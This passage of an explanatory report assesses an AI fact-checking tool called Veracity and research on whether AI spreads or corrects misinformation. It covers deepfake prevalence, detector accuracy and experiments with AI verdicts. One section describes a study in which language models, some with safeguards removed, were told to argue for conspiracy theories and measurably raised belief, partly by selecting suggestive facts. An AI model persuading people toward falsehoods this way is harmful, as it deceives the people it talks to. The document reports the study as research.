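The tool runs on Llama 3.3, which Meta released in late 2024. The team wrote instructions for the model but did not build it, and Godbout acknowledges that they have no control over it. The team wants to depend less on an American model over time. Tian and colleagues did not test Llama 3.3. They found that the benefit of search depends heavily on the main model, so the gains they measured for GPT-4 may not carry over to this tool.

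The credibility ratings come from earlier research and don't change when a site gets better or worse. The team is working on ratings that would change with what sites publish and how they link to one another. In one demonstration, the sources included Reddit, which surprised Godbout. A single rating means little for a site like this, where anyone can post.

The tool comes from Quebec but is particularly weak in French. In a French demonstration, it ranked Wikipedia as the most credible source, which Godbout considered a poor choice for that kind of claim. The same test in English found sources that the French version had missed. Godbout told Charest that there are fewer sources in French, which he regards as a structural limit rather than a malfunction. GPT-4 had already done worse in French without search, and search may widen the gap if the better evidence is in English.

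Results can also vary slightly when a user submits the same claim twice. A small change matters little at 90%, but under the 2025 rule a move from 61% to 59% would reverse the advice on sharing. The tool has trouble with claims that depend on a date the user hasn't given.

### What people ask it to check

Most of the group's experiments used claims chosen by professional fact-checkers. In *What do people want to fact-check?* (2026), Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues, including Rabbany, Godbout and Curtis, studied what ordinary people submit. They recruited 1,025 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to enter statements they were unsure about into the group's fact-checking tool. After dropping everyone who failed an attention check, they had 2,473 claims, all in English, from 457 people.

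The language model GPT-OSS-20B classified 64.3% of the claims as ones that public records, data or direct observation could settle, and another 14.3% as needing expert interpretation. It classified the remaining 21.4%, about 530 claims, as ones that no evidence could settle, including moral judgements, matters of taste and predictions. The researchers round this share up to "roughly one in four", although it is closer to one in five.

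The share is uncertain because no person checked the model's labels. The instructions also favored "unverifiable" in most close calls between that label and the need for an expert, which would raise the share. Some of the claims, such as a prediction about who will run for president in 2028, will become checkable.

The tool still scored these claims, giving them 40% on average, compared with 61% for claims that records or observation could settle. A reader who sees 40% beside a moral opinion may conclude that the opinion is probably false, when the tool has no basis for any number. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that fact-checking tools recognise such claims and tell users that evidence can't resolve them. This form of abstention would be easier than knowing when a factual answer is wrong.

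The study also suggests that the earlier test results may not fully apply to the public tool. Only 18.6% of the claims in the study were about politics and government, compared with 22.3% about science and technology, while LIAR-New consists entirely of claims from PolitiFact. Brooks reported in 2025 that the team would train and evaluate its app on Canadian politics and elections, which would correct the tests' American slant but not their focus on politics. However, the study's participants were paid to think of something to check, so people who come across a suspicious post may ask about different things.

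## Does AI do more to spread false beliefs or to correct them?

In experiments, a language model can talk people into a false belief about as effectively as it can talk them out of one. Nobody has measured which happens more often in ordinary life. The answer depends largely on how many people see falsehoods made with AI, how many believe them, and how many use AI to check what they read.

### The warnings

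In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Veracity paper by Curtis and colleagues cites this ranking in its first sentence but omits the two-year limit. The ranking is based on a survey of experts, so it measures their concern rather than the harm misinformation does.

A federal report warned of a future in which it would be "almost impossible to know what is fake or real". In early 2026 Brian McQuinn, who co-directs the Centre for Artificial Intelligence, Data and Conflict at the University of Regina, said in Global News' *As AI 'very quickly' blurs truth and fiction* that Canada was approaching that point "very quickly". He expects the United States to become a leading source of deepfakes aimed at Canadians, especially if independence campaigns in Alberta and Quebec grow. His research suggests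 that 83% of disinformation is passed on by ordinary Canadians who don't immediately realise it is fake.

So far, the effects have been milder than forecast. David Morrison, a senior official on the panel that warns Canadians about election interference, said the panel had seen no significant use of AI to interfere in the 2025 federal election, but added that it was "only a matter of time". McQuinn himself thinks Canadians are quickly learning to spot deepfakes.

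McQuinn also uses AI against disinformation. He helps lead CIPHER, a debunking tool from CIFAR. According to a Canadian Press story in the Calgary Journal, the software scans foreign media sites for dubious claims, which a human fact-checker then assesses. In one case it flagged a Russian outlet's report that Alberta was moving towards independence. In February 2026 the tool covered only Russian campaigns, with Chinese ones to follow. The Canadian organisation DisinfoWatch was using it at the time.

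McQuinn and Rabbany's group therefore agree that AI adds to the danger and can help counter it. CIPHER, unlike Veracity, leaves the verdict to a person. Rabbany's group also studies manipulation directly. In *Current Research*, Godbout lists papers he wrote with Rabbany on online influence campaigns and on simulating large-scale manipulation of social media.

### The case that the fears are overblown

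Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the opposing case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They responded to worries that generative AI would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing, and tailor it to each reader. They argued that the internet already held far more misinformation than people read, so demand rather than supply limited how much they read. They pointed out that people could already make a falsehood look credible, for instance by putting a false caption on a real photograph. They also doubted that tailored messages would persuade many more people, since the messages still had to reach the intended readers and hold their attention.

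Researchers still disagree about how much misinformation affects people. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, divide them into three camps. One thinks misinformation strongly influences opinion and behaviour, and another thinks it does little beyond creating false factual beliefs. Some researchers add that alarm about misinformation is itself harmful because it lowers confidence in democracy and increases support for limits on speech. The third camp, which includes the UK team, thinks particular falsehoods can seriously harm particular audiences.

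Godbout is closer to the sceptics than the Veracity paper's opening suggests. Mila's report of his public meeting concludes that fake content persuades few new people and mainly reinforces existing convictions. According to the report, the clearest damage comes from financial fraud, non-consensual sexual images and the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain when the public is so used to fakes that it dismisses real evidence as fake.

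### How much of it do people see?

Rabbany's group has measured one part of the threat, deepfakes shared around an election. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the vote on 28 April. They ran a deepfake detector on the images and used a second AI model to sort the flagged ones by apparent purpose. Rabbany is listed last of the five authors.

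The detector flagged 5.9% of the images (7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky). Of these, 49.4% were harmless, such as memes and illustrations, or had nothing to do with politics. Deepfakes made up 7.9% of the posts from X but drew only 0.5% of the views, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1%. But realistic fabricated scenes, though less common, got more views than most other political types, and they are the images people are most likely to mistake for news.

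Livernoche and colleagues call their estimate conservative because the detector caught only 77.9% of known fakes in a test. But it also wrongly flagged 0.8% of real images, which are much more common than fakes. Correcting for both errors gives a share of about 6.6% overall, slightly above the reported figure. For Bluesky, the corrected share is about 1.8%, slightly below the reported figure, and roughly a third of the flagged images there would be real. These corrections are rough because the error rates come from only 1,220 test images.

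Right-leaning accounts had 9.2% of their images flagged, compared with 3.9% for left-leaning accounts. Part of that gap arose because most of the left-leaning posts came from Bluesky, where deepfakes were rarer. On X alone, the figures were 9.7% and 6.5%.

These results support the sceptics' point about attention. But the study covers six days of still images and leaves out accounts with fewer than 100 followers. It also doesn't count text written by language models, the kind of easily produced false content that Veracity is meant to check. View counts also don't measure whether anyone believed what they saw.

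The UK team, from the charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, looked at possible harm instead. They examined 112 Full Fact articles published between January 2025 and March 2026 about content that AI produced or might have produced. They judged that 46 of the items had a substantive potential for harm, such as encouraging riots, enabling scams or damaging people's health. The other 66 had little or none, most often because too few people believed them (24 items), the topic was trivial (19) or the claim was only slightly inaccurate (17).

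Confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of Full Fact's checks in this period, up from 8% a year earlier. Fact-checkers choose claims that seem important, so these shares don't show how common such content is online. The fact-checkers were certain that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases. The harm ratings are judgements about what could happen, not counts of actual injuries or losses.

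### Can people or software spot the fakes?

The sceptics' argument about quality holds if AI fakes look no better than older ones. *OpenFake* (Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing 100 people 24 images each, half of them real. People were right 71% of the time overall. They recognised 88% of the fakes from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator from 2022, but only 49% of those from Google's Imagen 3, no better than guessing.

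Mila's *Unmasking deepfakes with AI* says that people detect fakes from modern models only half the time, but in the group's own study that was true only of Imagen 3. People recognised between 68% and 81% of the fakes from the other recent generators. They also mistook 28% of the real photographs for fakes, the kind of doubt that can let liars dismiss real evidence as fake (the "liar's dividend").

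OpenFake is a collection of three million real images and almost one million AI-generated ones for training detectors. The researchers measured their own detector by F1, a score that falls when a detector misses fakes or flags real images. It scored 0.99 on test images from the collection and 0.86 on images from social media. In the social media set, it caught 86.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the real images. At those rates, if 6% of the images in a user's feed were fake, about three in ten of the detector's warnings would be false alarms.

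Detectors also become outdated as image generators improve, so the group runs OpenFake Arena, a public site where people try to fool the detector and their successful fakes become new training data. Anyone can upload a suspicious image there. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 1B* (2026), a company's test of its own detector, reports 95.9% accuracy on Reddit images from a newer version of the collection.

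Even a perfect detector would show only whether AI made an image. It would flag an AI-generated cartoon that makes a fair point and miss a real photograph with a false caption.

### When AI gives a verdict

Fact-checking by a language model can fail even if the model is often right, because people may ignore it or trust it at the wrong times. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested this on 2,159 Americans in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023; published in PNAS in 2024). Each participant saw 40 political headlines, half true and half false, and said either whether they believed each one or whether they would share it. Some saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's, some could choose to see ChatGPT's, and some saw fact-checks written by people.

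The main outcome was discernment, measured as the percentage of true headlines a person believes minus the percentage of false headlines they believe. Human fact-checks raised it by 18.1 points. ChatGPT's checks lowered it by 4.5 points when everyone saw them and by 0.3 points when they were optional, but both changes were small enough that they could be due to chance.

ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, was poor at fact-checking true headlines. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but of the 20 true ones it called only three true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, puts its accuracy at 52% if "unsure" counts as wrong. The human checks always gave the right verdict, and the researchers collected the data on them a year later, so the comparison mainly shows that accurate checks work better than inaccurate ones.

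When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in the headline fell by 12.8 points. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9.1 points. The second result suggests a problem with the approach of Rabbany's group, which wants models to abstain when they are uncertain, but it is based on only two headlines.

A more recent experiment used a much better fact-checker. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave 705 Americans chatbots that ran on GPT-5.1 and searched the web. The bots provided a verdict, a short explanation and at least three sources. They classified between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after talking to a bot. The table shows the average change in the two studies.

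| Headline and bot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People followed the bot whether it called a headline true or false, so the benefit depended on how often it was right. When it answered "unverifiable", trust in false headlines fell in both studies, whereas DeVerna and colleagues found that belief in false headlines rose when the answer was uncertain. Trust in true headlines fell in one study and rose slightly in the other. The effect of an uncertain answer may depend on its wording, but neither experiment settles this.

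He and colleagues also made one bot lean left and the other lean right by varying the bots' instructions and the news sites they could search. The bots' political lean made little difference to how far people's views moved. In the second study, where participants picked a bot, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

He and colleagues required everyone to consult a bot, which real users don't have to do. When DeVerna and colleagues made ChatGPT's checks optional, people opened them for about half the headlines. Belief in headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false was 29 points higher among people who opened the check than among those who did not. This doesn't show that the checks caused the belief, because people may have looked up stories they already believed and then ignored the answer.

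### When AI makes an argument

A correction can also explain why a claim is wrong, and it can reach people before the falsehood does. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology. Before the 2024 US election, they recruited 4,293 registered voters and assigned each of them one of five rumours, on subjects such as voter fraud and voting machines. Some first read a short AI-written article that warned them about the rumour and gave accurate information, while others read about remote work. The participants then read an article promoting the rumour, adapted from the right-wing site Breitbart.

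Confidence in the rumour rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale without the warning and fell slightly with it. The warning's effect was smaller but still present a week later. These changes are modest, though the test was demanding because people read the misinformation after the correction. Once experts had refined the instructions for writing the articles, extra human review of each article made no difference. This supports using AI at scale, but the researchers had chosen the rumours in advance and didn't have to judge an unfamiliar claim on the spot.

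Pelrine and Godbout, without Rabbany, have helped test whether the same persuasive power works for falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

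| Model | Told to argue for | Told to argue against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

OpenAI's ordinary safeguards did little to stop GPT-4o from misleading people, but a simple instruction to be accurate reduced this effect by about two-thirds. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them, so belief in them fell by 14 points even when the researchers had told the model to argue in favour. The harm a model can do therefore depends on the choices of its developer and whoever writes its instructions, but people who want to spread falsehoods can pick a model that complies.

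Other results favour the truth. Arguing against a theory was more likely than arguing for it to cause very large changes of mind. It also reduced the share of people who said they would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points, while arguing for the theory had little effect on sharing. When a model corrected the false claims after the experiment, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But researchers gave them this correction immediately and told them they had been misled, whereas many people in ordinary life would never see a correction.

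GPT-4o could mislead people even with mostly accurate claims, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Veracity checks one claim at a time, so someone could paste in every sentence of such an argument, get a high score for each, and still end up with a false belief.

A detailed argument can persuade people even when it is wrong. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that detailed answers in a moderately confident tone moved people furthest towards the AI's position. More persuasive explanations from Veracity would therefore help when its verdict is right but do more damage when it is wrong.

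### Which experiments resemble Veracity?

The bots that He and colleagues tested are the closest match to Veracity, which also searches the web and gives a verdict with an explanation and sources. But Veracity runs on the older Llama 3.3, gives a percentage instead of a label, and doesn't have to consult established fact-checking sites. If it is less accurate than those bots, it will help users less and mislead them more.

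People also choose whether to use Veracity and what to ask it, as in DeVerna and colleagues' optional condition. Its users may be more curious than the average reader, or they may want support for what they already think. The researchers who tested advance warnings about election rumours avoided this problem by showing them to people who hadn't asked for them. The conversations about conspiracy theories were less like Veracity, because the model responded to each person's reasons over several turns.

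Curtis and colleagues report no test of whether Veracity helps its users tell true claims from false ones, and nobody appears to have published one since. They also want it to foster media literacy, which would require people to judge claims better without the tool. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, give some reason for doubt. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a persuasive chatbot that searched the web, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by 21% with the chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it was 15.3% lower than at the start. The sample is small and people judged only a few items at each session, so the decline needs confirming. A test of Veracity would need to measure how well people judge claims both while using it and after they stop.
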